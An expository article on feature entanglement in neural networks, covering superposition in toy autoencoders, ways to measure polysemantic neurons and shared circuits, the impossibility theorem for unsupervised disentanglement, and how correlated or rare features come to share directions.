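# Training data, architecture and optimiser as ways to reduce feature entanglement in neural networks

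## What feature entanglement is and how it is measured

Feature entanglement is the mixing, inside a neural network, of concepts that people would keep apart. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which uses numbers called weights to turn one list of numbers into another. Each entry in these lists is a neuron. Training runs example data through the network and adjusts the weights until the loss, which is the average error under a fixed formula, is low. Nobody decides in advance what a given neuron will represent. Researchers often find neurons in trained networks that respond to several unrelated things, or groups of components that are used for more than one task.

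Entanglement makes a network harder to understand and change. If one neuron represents two concepts, its value doesn't show which one is present, and switching it off disturbs both. Changes to the training data, the architecture (the number, width and wiring of the layers), or the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) and other training rules might reduce entanglement as the network learns. Researchers can also work on the network after training with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the network's activations as sums of a few learned directions.

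### Features as directions

For each input, a layer of m neurons produces m numbers, called its activations, which together mark a point in m-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is in French" or "contains a dog". According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a fixed direction in this space, and the activations are roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's value.

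Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, ran pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and both together through an image network. Adding the elephant's activations to the ball's gave approximately the activations for the joint picture. The same was true for photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together. Over ten examples, the sum matched the joint picture better than a baseline did in the network's activations, but not in the raw pixels.

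Some concepts do not fit this scheme. For example, some language models arrange days and months around a circle in a plane, so no single direction encodes the day or month. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the evidence and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes representation, in which activations are a sum of feature directions, from accessibility, in which a linear formula can recover each feature's value from that sum. Both matter for measurement. If only a few features are active on any one input, both are possible for a number of features that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

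### Signal and interference in a small model

Much of the theory starts from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which trains a tiny network on invented features. The input is a vector f of d feature values. Each value is zero with a set probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The features are sparse when most values are zero. The network multiplies f by a matrix W to get a vector h = Wf with m entries. This layer is a bottleneck because m is smaller than d. Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i.

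To get the features back, the network multiplies h by the transpose of the same matrix, adds a vector of constants b (the bias) and applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

output = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

A network that learns to reproduce its own input is an autoencoder, and this one is "tied" because a single matrix does both the packing and the unpacking. Training lowers the squared difference between the output and f. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write out what happens to one feature:

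reconstruction of fᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

The term ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ is the signal, and the sum is the interference. Every other active feature leaks into the reading of feature i in proportion to the overlap wᵢ · wⱼ between the two directions. Perpendicular directions have zero overlap, so they do not leak. But m dimensions can hold only m mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than m features must have some overlap. For d directions of length one, the sum of the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs is at least d(d − m)/m. For five features in two dimensions, this lower bound is 7.5. The ReLU and a negative bias then turn negative leakage and small positive leakage into zero.

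Using this model, Prieto and colleagues define a set of features as being in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other in the set and a single decoder can recover all of their values to within a chosen tolerance. They score recovery by R², which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Elhage and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any network that represents more features than it has dimensions. The stricter definition excludes features whose directions overlap so much that their values can't be recovered.

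Interference can also help. When Prieto and colleagues trained the tied autoencoder on lists of words that occur together in passages of Wikipedia text, interference from "December" added to the output for "Christmas". This improved the reconstruction because the two words tend to appear together. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) offers evidence, from a fairly small set of features with human ratings, that language models use alignment between related features to encode how they relate. A network with less overlap is easier to interpret, but it does not necessarily perform better.

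### Four kinds of entanglement

Researchers use "entanglement" and its near-synonyms for at least four conditions: polysemantic neurons, overlapping feature directions, aligned concept directions and shared circuits. A network can have one of these without the others.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, while a monosemantic neuron responds to one. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, A and B, each on its own neuron. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, A lies along (0.71, 0.71) and B along (−0.71, 0.71), so each neuron responds to both features. The dot product of the two directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so projecting the layer's activations onto A's direction recovers A exactly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this rotation to show that neurons can be polysemantic without interference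 between features. They also describe work by Lecomte and co-workers in which random starting weights led several features to share a neuron, although there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

Whether a rotation matters depends on the layer. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it treats the neuron axes differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. In a word embedding (the vector that stands for a word), no operation singles out the axes, so there is no reason to expect each neuron to represent one concept.

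The interference formula describes what happens when feature directions overlap. The smallest example has two features and one dimension. A tied autoencoder with zero bias can store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and decode them with ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is on, h is 1 and the output is (1, 0). If only the second is on, h is −1 and the output is (0, 1). If both are on, they cancel, so h is 0 and the output is (0, 0), the same as when neither is on.

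An overlap as large as geometry allows can be almost harmless or quite damaging, depending on how often the features are on together and what decoder reads them. If each feature is on independently with probability p, the error occurs only on the fraction p² of inputs where both are on. Shi and colleagues calculate that R² for each feature is then 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.99 when p is 0.01 and 0.89 when p is 0.1. Without the ReLU, the best linear decoder has an R² of 0.5 however rare the features are.

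Aligned concept directions can arise when researchers estimate directions from labelled examples. They collect activations for images with and without a concept, then fit a direction from one group to the other, called a concept activation vector. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, did this for the 40 labelled attributes of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. "Beard" and "necktie", which occur together mostly in pictures of men, had similar directions. Adding the necktie direction inside an image generator could also add a moustache.

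Part of this alignment comes from how the directions were estimated rather than from the network. Each direction was fitted separately, without accounting for the other concepts, so it reflected correlations among the labelled images. Erogullari and colleagues refitted the directions with a penalty on non-perpendicular pairs, leaving the networks' weights unchanged. In two image-recognition architectures, the directions became almost or entirely perpendicular within 300 passes of fitting, and they still separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before. A study that retrains a network on new data and then reports better-separated concept directions must therefore keep the labelled examples and the fitting method the same, or changes in them may explain the improvement.

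The mistake affects later conclusions. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) points out that a test of how sensitive a network is to one concept will also include the effect of an entangled one, with no sign that it has done so. *ICON decomposition* (2026) adds that a concept the network never used can look important merely because it correlates with one it did use.

Shared circuits are a form of entanglement in a network's computation rather than its storage. A circuit is the subset of a network's components that carries out a particular behaviour, and two tasks are entangled in this sense if they use the same circuit. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared ten tasks in five language models, using 500 input pairs per task. Arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in number words used similar circuits. Spelling out the same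 sums without calculating them used a different circuit, and the grammar tasks were largely separate from arithmetic. The models' architectures did not reserve components for either grammar or arithmetic.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models and found a less clear-cut result. They first built circuits from whole components, which were attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which transform it at each word. Circuits for unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, shared most of these components. The two studies used different tasks and also compared different parts of the circuits. Kisako and colleagues compared the connections between components, which can differ even when two circuits use the same components.

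### Measures and their blind spots

Each kind has its own measures, and they do not substitute for one another.

| Kind | Measure | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic neurons | Accuracy of a probe that may use only one neuron, or a few | High: the concept can be read from very few neurons |
| Overlapping feature directions | Sum of squared projections of all other directions onto wᵢ, after Elhage and colleagues | 0: no overlap; 1 or more: other features can set off this direction as strongly as its own feature |
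| Overlapping feature directions | Packing degree, after Shi and colleagues: features in superposition per dimension | Above 1: more readable features than dimensions |
| Aligned concept directions | Orthogonality, after Erogullari and colleagues: one minus the average absolute cosine with the other directions | 1: perpendicular to all; 0: aligned with all |
| Shared circuits | Circuit size: the fewest connections that reproduce a behaviour | Small: a compact mechanism |
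| Shared circuits | Intersection over union of two circuits | 1: identical; 0: nothing in common |
| Shared circuits | Specificity gap, after Li and Subramani: accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit, minus the average loss from removing other tasks' circuits | Near 0: the task's own circuit matters no more to it than the others do |

Measures of direction overlap need known directions, which are available only in toy models. They also don't account for how often features are active together, so the +1 and −1 pair gets the worst possible score even when its recovery is nearly perfect. Averages hide bad pairs, since two of 40 concepts with identical directions would each still score about 0.97 for orthogonality if every other pair were perpendicular. The packing degree accounts for recovery, but its value depends on the decoder. If features are rare and the tolerance is strict, the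 +1 and −1 pair scores 2 with an unrestricted decoder and 0 with a linear one.

A linear probe is a linear model trained on activations to test whether a concept can be read from them. A weak probe result does not show that a feature is missing, because the pair's linear score never rises above 0.5. Even networks with random weights make many properties of the input readable, so a strong result does not show that the network uses the feature. Restricting the probe to single neurons tests where a concept is represented, but gives little information about how much the network depends on that neuron. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Gurnee and co-workers in which removing a neuron that detected French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The inputs that activate a neuron most are even weaker evidence. Bolukbasi and co-workers,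 cited in the same survey, found coherent patterns for random directions about as often as for trained neurons.

The usual test of a circuit is to run it on a normal input, such as "The keys on the cabinet", while replacing everything outside it with activations from an altered input, such as "The key on the cabinet". If the network still prefers "are" to "is", the circuit is faithful. Kisako and colleagues extracted several circuits for each task, including the smallest set of connections that scored above 0.85 on this test, where 1 means that the full preference survives. Such a circuit may be small and still serve several tasks. Low intersection over union does not rule out sharing either, because a circuit found for one task may be able to carry out another. Kisako and colleagues therefore also ran each task through the other tasks' circuits.

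Ablation, the removal of parts of a network by setting their activations to zero, gives causal evidence of entanglement, but the result depends on the size of the unit removed. Li and Subramani measured a specificity gap, which is how much more a task is harmed by removing its own circuit than by removing another task's. The gap was 0.7 percentage points for circuits made of whole components and 29.4 points for circuits made of individual MLP neurons, so the same networks look highly entangled at the component level and well separated at the neuron level. However, the neuron circuits were unstable across examples of the same task. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 3.9% of each example's circuit, compared with 88.6% for components.

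Removing any part of a network also reduces its capacity, so Li and Subramani compared each ablation with the removal of a random set of the same size. Controlling for the choice of discovery method was harder. Two methods applied to the same task gave component circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave an overlap of 0.56. Comparing circuits across training set-ups means little unless the method and the unit stay the same.

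### Superposition in large models

Anyone can confirm superposition in the toy model by inspecting W, but in large language models it remains a hypothesis. *Representational Capacity* (2026), however, treats the results of sparse autoencoders as direct evidence for it. Its main example is Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, from which researchers extracted millions of interpretable features, far more than the number of dimensions in the layer they studied.

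That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researcher chooses how many directions a sparse autoencoder has. Shi and colleagues note that the extra directions are only candidates for the network's own features. They also report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Barez and colleagues add that these tools can find interpretable features where there is no superposition, and that polysemantic neurons can have other causes. The superposition hypothesis is still a plausible account of large models, and many researchers use it as a working assumption. But an experiment that lowers the overlap in a toy model shows only what can happen in a large one, so researchers still need to measure whether it does happen there.

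### The question in exact form

To estimate how much training data, architecture or the optimiser affects feature entanglement, researchers can change one of the three, hold the other two fixed, and compare the networks on the same entanglement measure at equal loss.

The comparison requires equal loss because a network can avoid entanglement by ignoring features. Suppose a network with one dimension stores only the first of two features and always reports the second as absent. It has no overlap, but if each feature is on 1% of the time, its total squared error averages 0.01, compared with 0.0002 for the network that stores the pair as +1 and −1. A comparison based on overlap alone would favour the network with fifty times the error. If the networks were trained on different data, their losses must also be measured on the same test set, because one training set may be easier than another.

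Even a clean comparison may not show which choice matters most, because the effect of one choice can depend on the others. If a network has two dimensions for two features, perpendicular directions recover both perfectly, however common the features are. If it has only one dimension, frequency determines which code is better: sharing the dimension gives a lower error than dropping one feature only when each feature is on less than half the time. Trained toy models also change with sparsity, switching between giving a feature its own dimension, having it share one and dropping it.

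Experiments by Prieto and colleagues show the same dependence across training data, architecture and optimiser. They trained the tied autoencoder on twelve features whose correlations run in a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the feature directions also formed a circle. With six to ten they formed opposite pairs, and with twelve they became perpendicular. In the Wikipedia experiment, 10,000 words represented in 200 dimensions formed clusters of related words. At 800 dimensions the clusters weakened, but weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, brought them back. Each factor can't be credited with a fixed share of the result, because the pattern came from correlations in the text, but width and weight decay determined whether it appeared in the weights.

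The levers also have no common unit that would let us equate, say, doubling a network's width with doubling a concept's frequency. A study that varies one lever widely and another narrowly will tend to favour the first. At most, calling a lever the "main" one can reasonably mean that a feasible change to it moves the chosen measure more than feasible changes to the others do, under most realistic settings of the rest.

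## Why independent factors in the data are not enough

A network can mix concepts even when they vary independently in its training data. Suppose a set of pictures shows balls of every size in every colour, so that the size of a ball gives no clue to its colour. A network trained on unlimited pictures of this kind can still end up with two neurons that each respond to a blend of size and colour.

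Researchers in disentangled representation learning study this problem. They treat each input as generated by a few factors of variation, underlying quantities such as size and colour. A representation is disentangled if each factor has its own coordinate in the network's internal description of the input. The entanglement here is polysemantic, and it can occur without a bottleneck or overlapping feature directions.

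### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone cannot single out the disentangled representation. The theorem has four premises:

- The data arise in two steps. A random draw fixes the factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), and a generator then turns them into an observation x, such as a picture.
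- There are at least two factors, and they are statistically independent, so their joint density is the product p(z₁) · … · p(z_d).
- The learner receives only x. It has no labels and no hint about which pictures share a factor's value.
- The generator may be any function, and nothing in the learner favours one generator over another.

Under these premises, infinitely many invertible functions f turn the factors z into new factors ẑ = f(z) that have exactly the same distribution, even though each new factor depends on every old one. A generator that undoes f and then draws the picture as before will produce the same pictures from ẑ, with the same frequencies. A representation that is disentangled for z is entangled for ẑ, and nothing in the pictures shows which set of factors is the real one. More data cannot help, because the result holds even with infinitely many samples, as *A Commentary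 on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out.

Two Gaussian factors make the simplest case. Let z₁ (size) and z₂ (colour) be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of points is round. Rotate it by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

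Both new factors have variance 1. Their covariance is (Var z₂ − Var z₁)/2 = 0, and because they are jointly Gaussian, this makes them independent. A generator that takes u₁ and u₂ can recover the size as (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and the colour as (u₁ + u₂)/√2, then draw the same ball. The same is true for rotation by any other angle, with the recovery formulas changed to match.

If the factors were spread evenly over a square, a plain rotation would visibly change their distribution by turning the square into a diamond. The proof therefore transforms the factors before rotating them. It first replaces each factor by its rank, the share of values below it, which is uniform between 0 and 1. It then maps each rank to the value with that rank in a standard Gaussian, which makes the cloud of points round. After a rotation that makes every new coordinate depend on every old one, it reverses the earlier steps.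 For two uniform factors and the 45-degree rotation above, the point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, −0.91), and finally (0.82, 0.18). The whole square maps onto itself and remains evenly filled. Only the rotation mixes the factors, because the other steps act on each coordinate separately.

The theorem depends heavily on the generator being allowed to be nonlinear. If it must be linear, curved recombinations of the factors are ruled out and the factors become recoverable. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) restates this classical result of independent component analysis (ICA). Independent factors in a linear mixture are identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the data determines them up to their order and scale, if at most one of them is Gaussian. More generally, *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) argues that too many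 functions preserve independence for it to yield a useful guarantee without a restriction on the mixing. Locatello and colleagues accordingly call for assumptions about both the model, which must favour some solutions, and the data, which must have arisen in a way that those solutions match.

### The experiment of 2018 and what followed

The theorem leaves open whether real training methods already carry suitable, unstated assumptions. Locatello and colleagues tested six methods, all variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), on seven sets of simple images. They trained each method on each set at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength, which produced more than 12,000 models. A VAE's encoder turns each image into a mean and a variance for every coordinate of the representation, and its decoder rebuilds the image from a random sample with those means and variances. A penalty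 pulls the samples towards independent standard Gaussians, and the variants strengthen or reshape this penalty.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, on average over the datasets. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the other 41%. A run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often beat a run with a poor seed and a good penalty strength. Finding the good runs without labels was also hard. Settings that had scored best on one dataset matched or beat a random choice on another in only 59.3% of trials, and in 54.9% when the disentanglement measure also changed. Every model had the same convolutional network, optimiser and batch size, so these percentages do not measure the influence of architecture or optimiser.

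Later work has traced one of the hidden assumptions to the way a standard VAE adds noise to each coordinate separately. This favours decoders in which small changes to different coordinates alter the picture in perpendicular directions. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) removed that bias by allowing a more flexible form of noise, while keeping the rest of the architecture, the training procedure and the pressure towards independence. The average disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes, and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites, which shows simple flat shapes. Scores varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.30 for the unmodified VAE on Shapes3D, but all five measures fell on both datasets. So the independence penalty, which many researchers had credited with the separation,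 did not produce it alone.

### When the factors are correlated

Real factors are seldom independent. Tall people, for example, tend to have long feet. By the impossibility theorem, entangled and disentangled models can fit the data equally well when the factors are independent. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that when the factors are correlated, a model that assumes independent coordinates, as a VAE does, can match the data perfectly only if its coordinates are entangled. If the model gave height and foot length a coordinate each, it would generate short people with very long feet more often than they appear in the data.

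Träuble and colleagues then trained 2,880 unsupervised models on images in which they had correlated one pair of factors. They drew the pair with probability proportional to exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)²/2σ²), where α puts c₂ on the same scale as c₁ and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. On Shapes3D, they correlated object size with viewing angle. The entanglement score of this pair rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as σ fell to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, while the median for the other pairs stayed at about 0.09. The score rose less on dSprites, from 0.11 to 0.17, and on MPI3D, which has images of a robot arm, from 0.16 to 0.20. In the entangled models, one coordinate typically followed the line along which size and angle rose together, and another followed the small deviations from that line. One such model could still reconstruct scenes with combinations of size and angle it had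 never seen, so entangled coordinates do not rule out generalisation.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that no encoder can place correlated factors in statistically independent parts of a representation, even when every factor is labelled. It proposes conditional independence instead, meaning that once a factor's value is known, its part of the representation should carry no further information about the other parts.

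In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) relax the independence requirement in another way, by requiring only that the support of the data factorise. The support is the set of factor combinations that can occur, however rarely. It factorises if every value of one factor can occur with every value of the others. Independence implies a factorised support, but the reverse does not hold. For example, if cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, animal and background are not independent, but their support still factorises if cows sometimes stand on sand and camels on grass.

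To turn this into a training rule, Roth and colleagues take the coordinates of a batch of inputs and form every combination of their values. They find the combination farthest from its nearest actual point and penalise that distance, known as the Hausdorff distance. If the batch contains (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the combination (1, 1) is missing and the distance is 1. Adding a point at (1, 1) reduces it to 0. Since a finite dataset cannot contain every combination of many factors, the penalty compares coordinates two at a time.

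They added it to a β-VAE, a VAE with an adjustable weight on the independence penalty, and tested all models on uncorrelated data. The scores are medians on a scale where 100 means each coordinate carries information about only one factor.

| Images | Correlation in the training data | β-VAE | β-VAE with support penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | None | 70.7 | 91.2 |
| Shapes3D | Three pairs of factors | 37.1 | 47.9 |
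| Shapes3D | One factor with all others | 38.0 | 63.5 |
| dSprites | None | 32.2 | 49.9 |
| dSprites | One pair of factors | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| MPI3D | None | 25.6 | 32.8 |
| MPI3D | One factor with all others | 11.8 | 16.1 |

The support penalty improved the results in every row. On MPI3D, the best results came with the weight of the independence penalty set to zero. But correlated data still lowered scores considerably. On Shapes3D, when one factor was correlated with all the others, the improved model scored below the plain β-VAE on uncorrelated data. The impossibility theorem also still applies when the support is factorised, because the recombined factors in the proof fill the same square as the originals, so their support factorises too. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they still rely on the autoencoder's built-in biases.

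Neither set of experiments distinguishes rare combinations of factor values from missing ones. At the strongest pairwise correlation that Roth and colleagues used, σ = 0.1, the formula makes the pairing of one factor's lowest value with the other's highest about 10⁻²² times as likely as a combination on the main line. That pairing has a nonzero probability but would be absent from any real dataset.

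### Which extreme combinations occur

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. It studies a linear autoencoder under constraints borrowed from biology. Neurons cannot have negative activity, the factors must be perfectly recoverable, and training minimises energy, which is the mean squared activity plus a penalty on the squared weights. The closest counterparts in ordinary networks are the ReLU and weight decay. A code is modular if each neuron depends on at most one factor.

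Suppose two factors, s₁ and s₂, are uncorrelated, have mean zero and range from −1 to 1. A mixed neuron computes s₁ + s₂ + b, while two separate neurons compute s₁ + b₁ and s₂ + b₂. Each constant is just large enough to prevent negative activity. The variances contribute the same energy in both cases, so the energies differ only through the constants, which contribute b² in the mixed neuron and b₁² + b₂² in the separate neurons. Each factor can reach −1, so b₁ and b₂ must both be 1 and contribute 2 in total. If both factors ever reach −1 in the same example, b must be 2 and contributes 4, so the separate neurons use less energy.

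Suppose the data no longer includes the corner (−1, −1). The points (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) each make up a quarter of the data, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) an eighth each. The means and the correlation are still zero, but the lowest value of s₁ + s₂ is now −1, so b = 1. The mixed neuron's penalty is therefore 1, lower than the pair's 2. Adding one example at (−1, −1) to a million others would barely change the averages, but it would raise the mixed neuron's penalty from 1 to 4.

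The full theorem extends this comparison to any number of factors. With every factor shifted to mean zero and oriented so that its minimum is no farther from zero than its maximum, the best code is modular exactly when every possible mixed neuron, with weights w, satisfies

(min Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

where ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ is the average product of two factors. Correlation therefore matters, but so does the shape of the data at its extremes. If all the extreme corners are present, the condition holds even for correlated factors. In the example without the corner, weights of (1, 1) give 1 on the left and 2 on the right, so the best code has at least some mixed neurons. Cutting off a small enough piece of a corner leaves the best code modular.

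Dorrell and colleagues confirmed the condition by deleting a single critical point from a dataset, which switched the best code from modular to mixed. They then trained nonlinear networks on small images with one lit pixel. Each network had to output two numbers from one to nine, one for the region containing the pixel and one for the pixel's position within that region. Removing corner combinations, where both numbers were extreme, caused much more mixing than correlations that kept every corner, even when the two numbers were equally dependent in both cases. Removing the diagonal combinations did not cause mixing. The same pattern appeared in an autoencoder for realistic rendered images.

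In another experiment, a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, tracked its position in a series of rooms and its distance from a reward. The reward was in one of two fixed places in some rooms and in a random place in the others. The network kept separate neurons for position and reward until every room had its reward in one of the two fixed places.

Rare corners matter partly because recovery must be perfect. When Dorrell and colleagues let the network give up some accuracy to save energy, it ignored very improbable points. Separation also depends on the training rule. When "what" and "where" were fully independent, the hidden layer separated them only under the biological constraints. This fits the impossibility theorem, since a rotated code carries the same information about the data and is worse only because it uses more energy.

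The range of the data can also mislead researchers looking for mixed neurons. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects with correlated positions, and each neuron encoded one object. To an observer who knew about only two of them, the neurons for the third object would seem to respond to both of those.

### Extra information that breaks the tie

Labels are the most direct way to choose between the rotated representations. Träuble and colleagues found the two entangled coordinates in their trained models and fitted a linear map from them to the two factors. With 100 labelled images, less than 0.02% of the dataset, the entanglement score of size and viewing angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation. With 10,000 it was still 0.15. The map corrected only the readout, because the network did not change. It also failed for some factors without a natural order,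 such as colour categories.

Paired examples can guide the model during training. If two pictures of a ball differ only in colour, only z₂ changes in the original coordinates, say by δ, while u₁ and u₂ both change by δ/√2 in the rotated coordinates of the Gaussian example. A training rule that limits how many coordinates change within each pair therefore favours the original axes, even without labels for which factor changed. Träuble and colleagues trained 360 models on such pairs, and many reached a perfect disentanglement score even though the pairs preserved the correlation in the data. Neighbouring video frames could supply similar pairs without labelling.

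Emerson, Myers and colleagues (2026) build the idea into the architecture in *Disentanglement by Prediction*. Their network identifies what changed between two views and represents the change as a sum of displacements, one per factor, with a displacement of exactly zero for any factor that did not change. They train it on reconstruction error alone, with no penalty for dependent coordinates.

Data from several known conditions can also distinguish the original factors from other independent ones. In the Gaussian example, suppose that the variance of z₁ rises to 4 at night while that of z₂ stays at 1. The covariance of u₁ and u₂ at night is then (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so the original factors are independent in both conditions but the rotated ones are not. Curved generators require more varied conditions. Wu (2026) notes in *Beyond ICA* that the standard results for Gaussian factors require more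 than 2d labelled conditions for d factors.

Interventions, which deliberately change some of the factors, provide similar variety and can also reveal which factors influence which. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove that the number of interventions needs to grow only logarithmically, that each may alter several factors at once, and that the learner need not know which ones. Their guarantees cover finite samples, unlike most of this theory, but are for linear mixtures. The kind of intervention also matters. According to *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026), the available interventions typically narrow the answer to a class of equivalent representations, not a single one.

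### Structural constraints and the newest results

The remaining approaches restrict the generator. Simon and colleagues assume that small changes in different factors alter the observation in perpendicular directions, and that all combinations of factor values are possible. With further technical conditions, such as a smooth and invertible generator, these assumptions identify the factors up to their order and a rescaling of each, even if the factors are correlated.

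Both requirements matter. A ball's position on a field can be described by length and width, or by distance and angle from a point. In each description, the two coordinates move the ball in perpendicular directions, but on a rectangular field only length and width can take all their values in every combination. Simon and colleagues tested the theory on 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that model the data's distribution. The unconstrained flows fitted the data but failed to recover the factors. Flows with a penalty on non-perpendicular effects often came close to perfect recovery, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. The test data came from generators that satisfied the assumption, so the tests provide little evidence about photographs or text.

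Nguyen and Fu consider exact perpendicularity hard to justify in practice, and instead require the factors to influence the observed quantities in sufficiently diverse ways. Roughly, each factor must dominate at least two observed quantities, raising one and lowering the other, so there must be at least twice as many observed quantities as factors. Their proof doesn't require independent factors or labels, and it allows every factor to affect every observed quantity. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also defines independence by how factors act on the observation rather than by how often they occur together. Its guarantees apply to groups of factors and extend to some non-invertible generators.

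Wu's result is closer to ordinary networks because it covers piecewise-affine generators, which include ReLU networks. It assumes that the factors follow a mixture of Gaussians, so the data come from several conditions, but the examples are not labelled by condition. Two conditions can be enough. The basic guarantee recovers the factors only up to an affine map, which can stretch, shift and rotate them. This rules out the curved alternatives but not the rotation in the Gaussian example. To obtain one factor per coordinate, Wu adds further assumptions about the mixture, including that the factors are independent within each component.

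These theorems rest on narrower premises than the result of Locatello and colleagues, so they do not contradict it. The narrower premises may not hold for real data, however. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) argues that ICA and its variants assume a globally invertible decoder, and that this assumption is wrong for data whose overall shape cannot be flattened into ordinary coordinates. The angle of a rotating object is a simple example, because it returns to its starting value after a full turn.

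### What follows for data and architecture

The impossibility theorem rules out success from independent, unlabelled examples when nothing in the model favours one generator over another. Changing either the data or the model can alter that result, so the theorem does not rank architecture above data. Träuble and colleagues obtained far better separation by changing the data to paired images, although they also needed a loss function that used the pairs. Simon and colleagues lost most of the separation on Shapes3D when they changed the form of the noise and kept the data the same. Dorrell and colleagues found that their networks needed both a suitable range of combinations in the data and a penalty on energy.

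The theorem also does not give the size of any effect, because it concerns exact equivalence between generators. It has no bearing on how many features a bottleneck can hold or whether two tasks share a circuit.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies the same reasoning to sparse autoencoders, which are used to read concepts out of a trained network. The features they find may be easy to interpret, but other sets of features may fit the activations too. Collecting more of the same activations would not show which set the network uses, though intervening on the candidate features could rule some of them out.

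## How feature frequency and correlation shape shared directions

A network can mix features such as size and colour even when each could have its own neuron. A bottleneck is another cause of mixing, because some directions must overlap if the network represents every feature. How often features occur, and which ones occur together, affects which features share directions and how much error the sharing causes.

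### Why rare features share directions

Overlap between two feature directions does no harm on inputs where both features are absent. Elhage and colleagues therefore split the average loss of their tied autoencoder by the number of features active at once. With 20 independent features, each active with probability 0.01, about 82% of inputs have no active feature, 17% have one, and fewer than 2% have two or more. If the probability is 0.5, only about 0.002% of inputs have fewer than two active features.

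When features are rare, inputs with only one active feature matter most, and on these the ReLU and the bias can filter out the interference. If two features point in opposite directions, or three point at 120 degrees to one another, the network reproduces every single-feature input exactly, even without the bias.

Errors appear when several features are active together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by placing red, green and blue 120 degrees apart in a plane. Equal amounts of the three cancel, so a dark red (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3), and no decoder can tell them apart. If every colour contains at most two of the three components, each point represents only one colour.

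Ivanitskiy and colleagues also prove limits on how many on-off features can be active at once if the tied network is to identify them correctly. For d features in m dimensions, with well-spread directions, identification almost always succeeds if the features are independent and the expected number of active ones is at most of order m/log d. If identification must succeed for every possible combination of active features, directions with equal overlaps allow only order √m of them to be active at once.

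In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions. They weighted each feature's squared error in the loss by its importance, which fell by 30% from each feature to the next. A linear network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A ReLU network did the same when all the features were always active. As the features became rarer, the less important ones began to share dimensions, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and eventually the most important ones did too.

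Common features produced less overlap only because the network dropped three quarters of them. Elhage and colleagues also warn that losses can't be compared across sparsity levels, because changing the sparsity changes the task.

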